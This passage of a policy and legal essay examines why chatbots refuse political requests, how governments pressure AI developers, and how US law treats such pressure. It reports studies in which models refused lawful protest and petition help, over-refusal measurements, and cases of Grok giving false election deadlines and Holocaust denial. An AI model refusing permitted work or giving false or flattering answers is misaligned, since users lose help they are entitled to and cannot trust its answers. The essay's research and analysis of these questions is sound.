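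Pan and Xu then tested other explanations. The same model refused more in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that Chinese-language training data was not the main cause. The gap also shrank considerably on milder political subjects, where it should have persisted if Chinese developers simply had weaker technology or different customers. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused the least, but it came out of a university, which may be the real reason. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

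Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, varying only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. One of them, Kimi, gave a detailed plan for a petition in Canada, but for the same petition in China it directed the user to official channels.

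The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organizing a rally or petition *in favor of* the government (54 percent) than help with writing criticism of it (42 percent). A general tendency to refuse criticism would not easily explain this difference. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which was harder on collective action than on complaint. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the pattern in the models came from regulation, training data or some other choice by the developers.

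Four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies. China's rules probably didn't cause this directly, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. There are at least three other possible explanations.

**Training data.** A government that controls its press can influence a model without contacting the developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public collection of training text shared long passages with material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers also gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its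 Chinese-language answers were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. This is good evidence that state media can change a model's tone. It explains the Board's results less well, because most of those models declined to make flyers but weren't especially favorable to restrictive governments.

**Concern for users' safety.** The Board's request for a flyer began "There is a protest in" and then named the jurisdiction. A model reached through a programming interface normally receives only the text, which gave no sign that the user was in Australia and some reason to infer that they would hand out the flyers at the protest itself, for example in Riyadh. The request therefore did not test the Board's worry that models might not help people in Brisbane who want to protest against China.

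Other results also suggest that Western models sometimes refuse to help people organize in dangerous places but will discuss the governments there. In the Board's test, most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. The American models Liu tested refused 15 percent of requests to organize something and 0.5 percent of requests for solitary research or writing. When Frank asked 46 models about subjects such as Tiananmen and about Western parallels such as the Kent State shootings, the leading Western models treated both sets of subjects alike.

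Models may follow a government's speech restrictions out of legal caution, even if that government never asked the developer for anything. All six developers in the Board's study tell their users not to break local laws. A model trained with that in mind might refuse to mock the king of Thailand because the user could be committing a crime there. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté, the offense of insulting a monarch, in almost all of its reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian kings.

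Known government pressure poorly predicts which leaders the models refused to make protest flyers about. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts in July 2025, but eight months later Grok 4 Fast never refused to make a flyer about anyone, including President Erdoğan. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made all five flyers against Erdoğan and refused all five against King Sihamoni of Cambodia, even though Cambodia probably has no more influence over Google and Meta than Turkey does.

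A developer's own choices also matter. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) found significant differences over progressive values even among American models, whose developers are all under the same government.

### What would tell the causes apart

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate political refusals from safety refusals by removing the potentially harmful part of the request. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, they built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts from censored tweets and from questions that are sensitive in China. They then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. They counted a refusal here as censorship because the question itself was harmless, and found some in most of the seven models they tested.

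This is a sensible way to detect excessive caution, but "censorship" is too strong a word for what it measures. Google's restriction on election questions would fail the test even if no official had ever asked for it. To find the cause, researchers need evidence that differs from one explanation to another:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Could joint refusal help? |
|---|---|---|
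| A government demand | Answers change soon after a dated demand, or company records show that it led to the change | Yes, if the developers are free to refuse |
| Training data | The slant exists before the developer's later training and weakens when the developer removes the suspect text | No |
| Concern for users' safety | Refusals fall when the user is plainly out of danger | No |
| Legal caution | Legal advice or instructions to raters mention a country's speech laws | Perhaps, if developers share the same fear of prosecution |

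Outsiders could easily collect some of this evidence. They could repeat the Board's flyer request and add a sentence saying that the user lives in Brisbane and will protest there. If the refusals disappeared, safety or local law would be the likely reason for them. Outsiders could also ask each chatbot the same questions every week, including some whose answers could change without becoming refusals, such as how to rank presidents. A sudden change a few days after an official's letter would be some evidence that the letter caused it, though the developer might have released a new model that week for other reasons.

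The companies hold the most direct evidence in their instructions to raters, legal advice and correspondence with officials. The Board wants developers to disclose government requests that affect outputs.

Whether a coalition would help depends on why a model refuses. If Llama's refusals about the Cambodian king came from its training data, they would continue even if every developer pledged to reject Cambodian demands, because no demand caused them. Meta could fix the problem alone by testing and retraining its model. Legal caution is a harder case. Nobody has made a request, but a company's fear of prosecution may be reasonable, and it might be less afraid if its competitors took the same risk.

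Chinese developers face real demands but can hardly join together to refuse them. American developers are much freer to refuse, but there is little evidence from their models' outputs that the models follow government demands. None of these studies tested whether a chatbot's answers changed after an American official complained.

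## Which government demands deserve to be resisted

Developers who want to resist only illegitimate demands need a standard for recognizing them. One company's rules won't work for a group, and American constitutional law has no authority in a Turkish court. International human-rights law is a better candidate because most governments have formally accepted it. But China signed the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, without ratifying it, and Saudi Arabia did neither.

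### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Since it covers receiving, a user has an interest in a chatbot's answer whether or not anyone regards the model as a speaker. Paragraph 3 allows a government to restrict this freedom on three conditions:

1. **A clear law.** The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, takes this to mean a public rule that is precise enough for people to follow and doesn't leave officials free to decide as they like.
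2. **A listed aim.** The aims are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. Sparing a government embarrassment is not among them.
3. **Necessity and proportion.** The restriction must be needed for that aim, and it must be the least intrusive measure that would work.

The Covenant binds only governments. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies but are not legally binding. The Oversight Board explains that, under Principle 23, companies should "seek ways to honor" human rights when local requirements conflict with them. The Board interprets Principle 19 to mean that developers should help the businesses that build on their models understand when government pressure has influenced an answer. The Global Network Initiative adds that companies should comply with applicable laws, uphold human rights as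 far as they can, and be able to show what they did.

The Guiding Principles ask a company to comply with the law as narrowly as possible rather than break it. For a chatbot, that usually means a system instruction or filter that applies only in one country. The Global Network Initiative thinks that when governments restrict a model's outputs by controlling its inputs, such as its training data, the effects are likely to be disproportionate. It also warns that the damage is hard to undo because retraining a model is difficult.

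### Six hard cases

Thailand punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison for each offense. The law is public, and Thai governments defend it on grounds of national security. It still fails the test, because the Human Rights Committee holds that heads of state are legitimate targets of criticism and that the penalty for an insult shouldn't be harsher because of who was insulted.

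A developer with employees in Bangkok can't simply ignore Thailand's lèse-majesté law. It can restrict answers for users in Thailand, tell them why, and leave everyone else's answers alone. When the Oversight Board used an Australian internet address to ask Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the Thai king, the model refused and cited lèse-majesté. Even someone who accepts Thailand's right to have this law should object to that refusal, because it applied the law outside Thailand.

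Demands to suppress Holocaust denial are harder to judge. German law makes it a crime to deny the Nazi genocide publicly in a way likely to disturb the peace, punishable by up to five years in prison. The Human Rights Committee has taken different positions on such laws. In 1996 it upheld France's conviction of the denier Robert Faurisson because it found that the restriction protected Jews from antisemitism. In 2011 it wrote that laws penalizing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. In the United States, the First Amendment protects Holocaust denial.

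Chatbot users, though, lose little when a model obeys the German ban. The ban leaves room for teaching and research, so a model can still explain to a student what deniers claim and why they are wrong. Developers also have their own reasons not to want a model that denies the Holocaust. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation. xAI's competitors had little apparent reason to join xAI in defending that answer. They would have a better case for resisting together if a European court ordered them to make their models refuse the subject worldwide.

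The state attorneys general who complained about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs in December 2025 used much the same method as Andrew Bailey had in Missouri. In both cases, officials who could enforce consumer-protection law wrote public letters to several companies but issued no binding order. On a strict reading, both letters fail the first condition because neither is a law.

That seems too harsh on the December letter. A chatbot that assures a psychotic user that his neighbors are spying on him can injure him, and protecting health is a listed aim. The officials also had nothing to gain politically from a less flattering chatbot. The danger is that a later attorney general could apply the letter's word "delusional" to the belief that the 2020 election was stolen, or to the belief that it wasn't. A company could reasonably test its model more thoroughly for harm to vulnerable users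 and still refuse an official's list of delusions.

Child-safety rules have an even stronger aim, and most people would want companies to obey them. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, in an inquiry that PPC Land (2026) describes as focused on children. Such rules become a problem when they are disproportionate. A rule that made every answer suitable for a ten-year-old would keep a great deal from adults, and one that made all users prove their age with an identity card would end anonymous use. The Global Network Initiative asks governments to let people use AI in ways that protect their identity.

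Election information includes both facts about voting and judgments about candidates. After Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in many states, wrote an open letter asking Elon Musk for a correction, and Grok began directing people with election questions to an official voting site. This was informal pressure from politicians about political content, but it was reasonable because anyone could check the deadlines and the officials had made their request public.

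A general ban on election "misinformation" is different because it lets incumbents decide what counts as misinformation during a campaign. In a 2017 joint declaration, free-expression monitors from the UN and three regional organizations rejected general bans on vague categories such as "false news" and "non-objective information".

Finally, a government that buys a model for its own staff is mostly deciding how its employees will work. The Treasury restricts nobody's speech by asking for a drafting assistant that never offers opinions on tax policy. This changes if the tool answers the public, as the chatbot on America.gov does, or if the vendor has to change the model it sells to everyone else. The federal purchasing order on "woke AI" is hard to classify because it doesn't settle whether a vendor must change its model for other customers.

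### When two governments disagree

A developer that has decided to resist illegitimate demands may still face opposite demands from two authorities. The FTC says Colorado has created such a conflict.

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, required companies to take care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. Three days later, PPC Land reports, a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. In May, the legislature replaced the law with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

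The FTC found that the replacement posed many of the same concerns. In announcing its proposed policy statement, the commission said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Under its theory of deception, a state's orders don't excuse a developer for secretly making a model less accurate. If the FTC is right about Colorado, a developer that resists either authority will be obeying the other.

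The text of the new law gives this reading little support. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Developers must give their customers documentation, including a tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The customers must tell people when they use such a tool and, if the decision goes against someone, explain the tool's role within 30 days. They must also let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. No clause requires anyone to change an output. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

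Any pressure comes from liability. Under the new law, an applicant who suffers unlawful discrimination may sue the developer as well as the employer, and the court divides the fault between them. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC objects to this because a developer might constrain its model to avoid being sued for what a customer does with it. The concern has some basis, and the Global Network Initiative similarly warns that shifting liability for AI content onto intermediaries encourages them to censor too much. But the Colorado General Assembly limited the risk considerably by making a developer liable only to the extent that the customer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The FTC's complaint about liability for any "foreseeable use" fits the repealed law better.

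To see where a real conflict could arise, suppose a developer sells a model that scores job applicants in Denver, and the model marks people down for gaps in their employment. This hurts women who took time off to raise children. If the model merely copied the prejudices of past managers, and gaps don't predict how well anyone works, removing that factor makes the scores more accurate and should please both authorities. If gaps do slightly predict who will quit within a year, and that is what the employer wants to know, removing them makes the scores less accurate. The developer then has four options:

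| What the developer does | Risk in Colorado | Risk from the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the factor | A discrimination suit, with part of the fault | None under this theory |
| Removes it without telling anyone | Lower | A possible deception case |
| Removes it and says so prominently | Lower | Probably small |
| Stops selling the model for hiring and forbids that use | Little or none | None under this theory |

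Changing a model to satisfy Colorado puts a developer at odds with the FTC only if the developer doesn't disclose the change. Steptoe suggests prominent disclosure as a way to comply with both, although the FTC has given little guidance on what would be enough. Arnold & Porter doubts that a general statement that the model complies with anti-discrimination law would be sufficient. The FTC may also want the disclosure to reach the people the model scores, who never bought it and may not know its name.

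Companies can disclose the changes they make, which weakens the FTC's argument that federal law overrides Colorado's. A court can find such a conflict when a company can't obey both laws, but disclosure apparently lets a company do both. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the federal one by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court had tested that theory when the commission published it.

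Neither side fully passes the human-rights test. Colorado's statute has a proper aim, equal treatment, but its draft rules are less clear than they should be. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the rules presume a tool influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw the tool's output and the decision agreed with it. An employer can rebut the presumption, but it applies even when a careful reviewer reached the same answer independently. The state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. Much of the rest of the Chamber's complaint concerns deadlines, trade secrets and compliance costs. These are ordinary business objections, and a coalition for free expression would quickly lose credibility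 if it took them up.

The FTC also has a proper aim, since nobody has a right to deceive customers, and the disclosure it asks for is a light remedy. But its draft is too vague, and unlike Colorado's law it covers what an ordinary chatbot says about politics. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". For these reasons, the FTC's draft deserves more resistance than Colorado's law. But it is still a proposal, so developers have nothing to refuse yet, and the sensible way to resist is to argue against it.

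### The democratic objection

Many people will think that companies have no right to make these judgments. Voters chose Colorado's legislators and can remove them, but they have no such power over the people who run OpenAI or xAI, whose models already reflect their companies' outlook. When several such companies agree to defy a law, a handful of executives overrule an electorate. This seems worse when the companies are foreign. An American developer that refused to apply Germany's ban on Holocaust denial would be imposing an American view of free speech on Germans, who have their own reasons for the ban.

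Appealing to human rights doesn't answer this objection, because people disagree about what those rights require. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that when citizens disagree in good faith about rights, their elected legislature has a better claim to settle the matter than judges do. This argument applies more strongly to companies than to judges, who at least hold public office, hear both sides and publish their reasons.

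Waldron assumed a society with democratic institutions in reasonably good order, so his argument does not support China's content rules or the demands of a monarch whom nobody can vote out. Even in a working democracy, his argument is open to three replies.

One reason to resist many demands is that they never went through the democratic process. Missouri's legislature did not pass a law on how chatbots should rank presidents, so Bailey's official letter expressed only his own opinion. A company that refused him would have defied an official without disobeying any law passed by voters' representatives.

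Another argument for resisting some demands is that they are made in secret. Voters can punish a government for a bad speech law only if they know about it. If a minister privately asks a developer to soften its model's answers about a scandal, voters haven't approved the request and can't object to it later.

The last reply is that incumbents have an interest in silencing criticism. Elections give a government authority partly because its opponents were free to attack it, so a majority that restricts those attacks weakens its own claim to obedience. John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) makes a version of this argument for American judges, saying that courts should keep the channels of political change open. The argument also applies to statutes, however large the majority that passed them.

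These replies convincingly justify refusing Bailey and evading a ban on mocking the president, but they don't justify defying a public, democratically enacted law on child safety or hiring because a company thinks it unwise. The objection is also no help when elected governments disagree. Colorado's new law passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The FTC's proposal passed 2-0 among appointed commissioners, a much less impressive vote, but they were carrying out an order from an elected president.

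### Distinctions that developers could share

Whether a demand is a formal law or an informal request is a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. Thailand's law is a bad one, and the secretaries of state were right to make their informal request. The distinction still affects a company's options, because a company can decline an informal request without breaking any law, but a binding order forces it to choose between going to court, complying narrowly and leaving the market.

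Openness is a better guide to which demands companies should resist. An official with a good reason for a request can usually state it in public, and companies can agree to publish requests without agreeing on which ones are justified. Publication sometimes has to wait. If a government lab discovers a phrase that gets a model to explain how to make nerve gas, the developer should fix the problem first and can disclose the request afterward.

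The distinction between viewpoint and harm matters most, but it is also the easiest for officials to abuse, because almost any viewpoint can be described as harmful. Bailey called a ranking of presidents a consumer-protection problem. India's ministry cited threats to election integrity after Gemini gave an unflattering answer about the prime minister. On many subjects, developers would dispute the classification as much as officials do. xAI went to court over Colorado's first law, while another company might regard correcting for bias as routine engineering. The FTC's examples of marketing, which PPC Land lists, include "truth-seeking" for Grok and "safe, accurate, and secure" for Claude. Companies that market their models so differently will probably disagree on what counts as ideology.

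Developers could agree more easily on a narrower rule. Under it, no developer would change an answer about an official, or about that official's party or government, because the official asked, unless a binding order required it or the answer contained a factual error that anyone could check. Developers could apply the rule without taking a view on antisemitism, Trump or Modi. It would also protect companies of every political leaning, since a Democratic attorney general may one day object to Grok's answers about a Democratic president. The rule would have covered the Missouri letters and still allowed xAI to correct Grok's ballot deadlines. Each company would still have to decide for itself on the FTC and Colorado.

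## The law on informal government pressure over speech

For more than sixty years, the Supreme Court has held that officials can violate the First Amendment through informal pressure as well as formal orders. The law therefore favors a developer that refuses an official's request to change an answer. But somebody has to bring the case, and companies under pressure seldom do. If American courts reliably protected these companies, each developer could refuse alone and sue over any retaliation, and the case for a coalition would be much weaker.

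### How courts tell persuasion from coercion

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a commission that Rhode Island had created to educate the public about indecent books. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable for minors and asked for their cooperation. It reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions and that the police also had the lists. Police officers then visited to see what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court held that it was running a system of informal censorship. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), the justices did not rule out contact by officials who genuinely want to help a business comply with the law.

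The leading modern case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. Her agency was investigating NRA-endorsed insurance that allegedly covered intentional crimes with guns and was illegal in New York. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo allegedly told one insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also wrote to insurers and banks about the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA, and several companies stopped doing business with it.

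All nine justices agreed that the NRA had a valid First Amendment claim if these allegations were true. Vullo could criticize the NRA harshly and hope that others would follow her, but she could not use the state's power over insurers to punish its advocacy. Her agency had real violations to pursue, since two insurers had admitted selling illegal coverage, but that did not permit her to offer insurers leniency in exchange for helping to suppress the NRA's speech.

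The Court considered four factors developed by lower courts to decide whether an official was persuading or coercing: the official's word choice and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. It gave much weight to authority, since a company is less free to ignore someone who can fine it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to stress that the factors are only guideposts, and that the question is whether a reasonable person could take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech.

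Genevieve Lakier offers a bolder reading of *Vullo* in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026). Lakier argues that whether officials break the rule depends on their intent. They break it whenever they deliberately use informal power to get around the First Amendment's limits on their formal power. Under this reading, it doesn't matter how large the threat is or whether it succeeds, and a promised benefit counts as much as a threatened harm.

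Many lower courts had required much more. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether the government's pressure was strong enough to overwhelm the private company's own judgment. Lakier objects that businesses often give in to far milder pressure, because they have to deal with the same officials again and gain little from defending someone else's speech.

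Lakier is right that *Vullo* is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's approach, since the Court treated an inducement as potentially coercive and never asked whether the insurers' will had been overwhelmed. Her emphasis on intent is more debatable. The Court said it was not breaking new ground, and its test depends partly on how a reasonable recipient would understand the official, which can differ from what the official meant. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the line between persuasion and coercion still depends on the facts and context of each case. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in a different case a month later, drew three factors from *Vullo*, including how the pressured company had reacted, which is not essential under Lakier's reading.

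Suppose a White House aide tells OpenAI that more favorable answers about the president would help it get government contracts, and OpenAI ignores him. Lakier would call this a First Amendment violation. A court that required overwhelming pressure would not, and a court that weighed the context might rule either way. A developer deciding whether to refuse can't be sure which test a court will apply.

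### The Missouri letters under the four factors

Andrew Bailey's letters about chatbots' rankings of presidents are a good test, especially when read with his public statements, which Platformer quoted.

| Factor | Evidence of a threat | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | Bailey promised to "aggressively push back" and called the answers propaganda | The letters requested voluntary compliance |
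| Regulatory authority | His office enforces Missouri's consumer-protection statute | He had no power to remove the federal immunity he mentioned |
| Perception of a threat | A careful company would have prepared for a lawsuit | No recipient has said that it felt threatened, or is known to have changed an answer |
| Adverse consequences | He said that deceptive chatbots "may very well violate Missouri law" | He named no penalty and filed no suit |

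The evidence of a threat is stronger on three of the four factors, and the only real weakness is on whether the government's message was perceived as a threat. Lakier would give that weakness little weight, but a judge who followed Alito would give it a good deal.

Bailey's best defense is that he was investigating fraud, which is part of his job. If Microsoft had promised neutral answers and secretly rigged them, the First Amendment would not necessarily protect it. But he began with an answer he disliked and inferred the fraud from it. Evelyn Douek told Platformer that his theory was so ridiculous that calling a lawyer was almost a mistake. Under *Vullo*, an official also cannot easily excuse a threat against speech by citing a statute he is entitled to enforce.

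Microsoft would probably have won on the merits if a court had reached them, but Google's experience in Mississippi suggests how hard it can be to get that far. In 2014 the state's attorney general, Jim Hood, sent Google a 79-page subpoena after a long campaign over what its search engine and YouTube displayed. Google sued, and a district judge blocked the subpoena. In 2016 an appeals court lifted that block because Google faced no penalty unless Hood first went to court, where Google could raise its objections. Missouri could have argued that Microsoft likewise faced no penalty for refusing a request for voluntary compliance unless the state went to court.

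In May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to a target of government pressure, the liberal watchdog group Media Matters. The group had reported that X placed advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, then opened a consumer-protection investigation and demanded the group's records. The court upheld an order stopping him, finding that Media Matters would probably show he had retaliated against it for its reporting. A developer that received a Missouri letter could cite this decision, though Media Matters had evidence that the investigation had already made its journalists hold back stories.

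### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech, and whose

All of this assumes that a chatbot's answer is speech. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment; the plaintiff must also show how it punished or suppressed someone's speech. That was easy to show for the NRA, but it is harder for the chatbot ranking that put Donald Trump last, because no person wrote it.

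Two Supreme Court decisions help the developers. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that games communicate ideas and that free-speech principles don't change with each new medium. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on how platforms handle users' posts, the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's speech. A state may not interfere with those choices to get a balance of views it prefers, and Bailey seemed to want something close to that kind of interference.

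People write the scripts of video games, and people wrote the moderation rules in *Moody*, but OpenAI's staff probably never saw the ranking of presidents before the non-profit published it. The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still expresses anything when it lets an AI system judge which posts are hateful.

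Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the words were speech at all. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is one district judge's preliminary view, but it shows that developers can't assume the First Amendment protects what their models say.

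In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) concludes that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of whoever edits it. Mei is unhappy with the result because the same protection would hinder laws against sexual deepfakes and large-scale political misinformation. If developers rely on this protection against Bailey, others will probably use it against child-safety rules.

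There are at least two ways to find a protected speaker or listener in a chatbot conversation. One is to look at the developer's choices about how its model should treat a subject. Nobody at the company writes the model's rankings of politicians, but somebody decided whether it should give them when asked, just as a newspaper's editor decides whether to endorse candidates. An official who demands a different policy is interfering with that decision. A developer could most easily prove it had made the decision if it had already published rules for how its model should behave.

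The user also has a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not decide whether the foreign publishers had any. A court could protect chatbot users the same way, without deciding that a model or its developer is speaking. Even the judge in Garcia's case let the company raise its users' right to receive speech.

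I would expect courts to accept one of these arguments when an official attacks a chatbot's political views, which are the clearest case.

 

But a developer that claims the outputs as its own speech weakens its claim to immunity under Section 230, the federal protection that Bailey mentioned, which covers content that other people create. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression under *Moody*, so the immunity didn't cover them. If a developer tells one court that its chatbot's answers are its own speech, the next family that sues it will use that position to argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

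### Who can bring the case

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. According to Platformer, Bailey was one of the lead plaintiffs a year before he wrote to the chatbot companies. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. To have standing, a plaintiff must have an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

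The platforms had their own reasons to remove false medical claims and had begun doing so before much of the government's pressure. The plaintiffs could not show that particular officials had caused particular removals. Because they wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials were likely to cause more removals of their posts soon. They also argued that they had a right to hear what other people would have posted. The Court replied that this would let any user sue over anyone's censorship, and it required a specific connection between the listener and the speaker.

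Chatbot users would find it even harder to prove that an official changed what they saw. A person whose post disappears knows what is missing, but someone who asks ChatGPT about the president never sees the answer it would have given before an official complained. Answers also vary between attempts. A user may have a closer connection to an answer she requested than the *Murthy* plaintiffs had to strangers' posts, but she would still have to trace the change to an official.

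The developer has none of these problems. It received the demand, knows what it changed and why, and can document the harm, so it is by far the best plaintiff. The publishers sued in *Bantam Books* and the NRA sued in *Vullo*, while the distributors and insurers that officials had pressed did not. But a chatbot's answer has no outside author who can sue when the company gives in, so for a ranking of presidents the developer may be the only possible plaintiff.

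Two recent cases about apps and groups that track immigration agents show what outsiders need to challenge government pressure. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where people reported Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) activity around Chicago, and Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of that activity. Facebook removed the group and Apple removed the app after federal officials complained. On 17 April 2026, a federal judge in Illinois found that Rosado and Kreisau were likely to win against Pam Bondi and Kristi Noem, the former attorney general and former homeland security secretary.

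*The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (Goldman, 2026) explains why the judge found that *Murthy* did not bar the case. Facebook and Apple had each reviewed the material and found that it met their rules, but they reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them. The officials then publicly took credit. Bondi told Fox News that her department had demanded the removal of a similar app, ICEBlock. Both officials also talked about prosecutions, and the judge regarded these statements as "thinly veiled threats".

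The case was unusually easy because the defendants had supplied much of the evidence themselves. Goldman, a law professor who has followed such lawsuits for years, asks whether the result would have been the same if Bondi and Noem had merely thanked the companies for their help. He had earlier counted six jawboning cases in the Ninth Circuit, all won by the defendants.

The remedy was also limited, because the judge could restrain the officials but could not order Facebook or Apple to restore anything. That was the companies' own editorial choice. The government later agreed to permanently end its censorship of the group and the app, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. But Eyes Up had been out of Apple's App Store for about six months when the judge ruled.

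The maker of ICEBlock, Joshua Aaron, brought his own suit in Washington in December 2025. He asked the court to declare that Bondi had unlawfully coerced Apple and to bar further threats (Bloomberg Government, *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App*, 2025). Apple is not a party. The government has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple may have acted for its own reasons and that the word "demand" in a public statement doesn't prove coercion. In *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* (2026), Calvert expects the outcome to depend on what Bondi told Apple in private, which Apple knows but Aaron does not.

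### When the government is the customer

The government has more freedom when it buys a model. An agency that puts a chatbot on its website is largely choosing its own words, and the First Amendment does not require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. But the Supreme Court has held for decades, under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, that the government may not use a benefit, even one it could withhold entirely, to make people give up their freedom of speech.

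The Court drew the line between these principles in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required organizations that received federal money for fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement for the American groups that had sued, reasoning that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

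Under this test, where a developer changes its model to comply with the federal order on "woke AI" matters constitutionally. An agency that asks for a special system prompt on its own copy is defining what it buys. If the agency insists that the developer retrain the model sold to everyone, its demand extends to speech it doesn't pay for.

The hard case in between is one where the agency asks only about its own copy, but the developer retrains the shared model because maintaining two would cost too much. The government can reply that the developer made a business decision, and a court might well agree. The developer would answer that officials knew no company could afford a separate model. Its claim would be stronger if the contract or the officials' messages showed that they wanted the change to extend beyond the agency's copy. The 2013 case also concerned grants, and courts may allow the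 government more control when it is buying a product for its own use.

The First Amendment separately protects government contractors from retaliation for their speech, subject to the government's legitimate interests as a customer. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), after a Kansas county ended its contract with a trash hauler who had criticized it. A federal judge applied the law on retaliation in 2026 when ruling for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. An agency may therefore reject a model that performs badly, but it may not cancel the contract because the developer's chief executive criticized the president.

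### Why strong cases stay out of court

The most obvious gap in the law is that government pressure can stay secret. Will Creeley, the legal director of FIRE, told a Senate committee that only the government and the platforms know whether an official intervened, and that usually neither wants to say (*Testimony of Will Creeley*, 2025). FIRE has drafted a model law that would require federal agencies to disclose their contacts with social media companies about content.

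Damages are also hard to win. As Creeley explained, people can't sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment violations, so an official who loses usually only has to stop. A federal statute from 1871 allows damages against state officials such as Bailey, but they don't have to pay if the law was not clearly established when they acted. In July 2025, an appeals court dismissed the NRA's damages claim against Vullo on this ground, a year after the NRA won unanimously in the Supreme Court.

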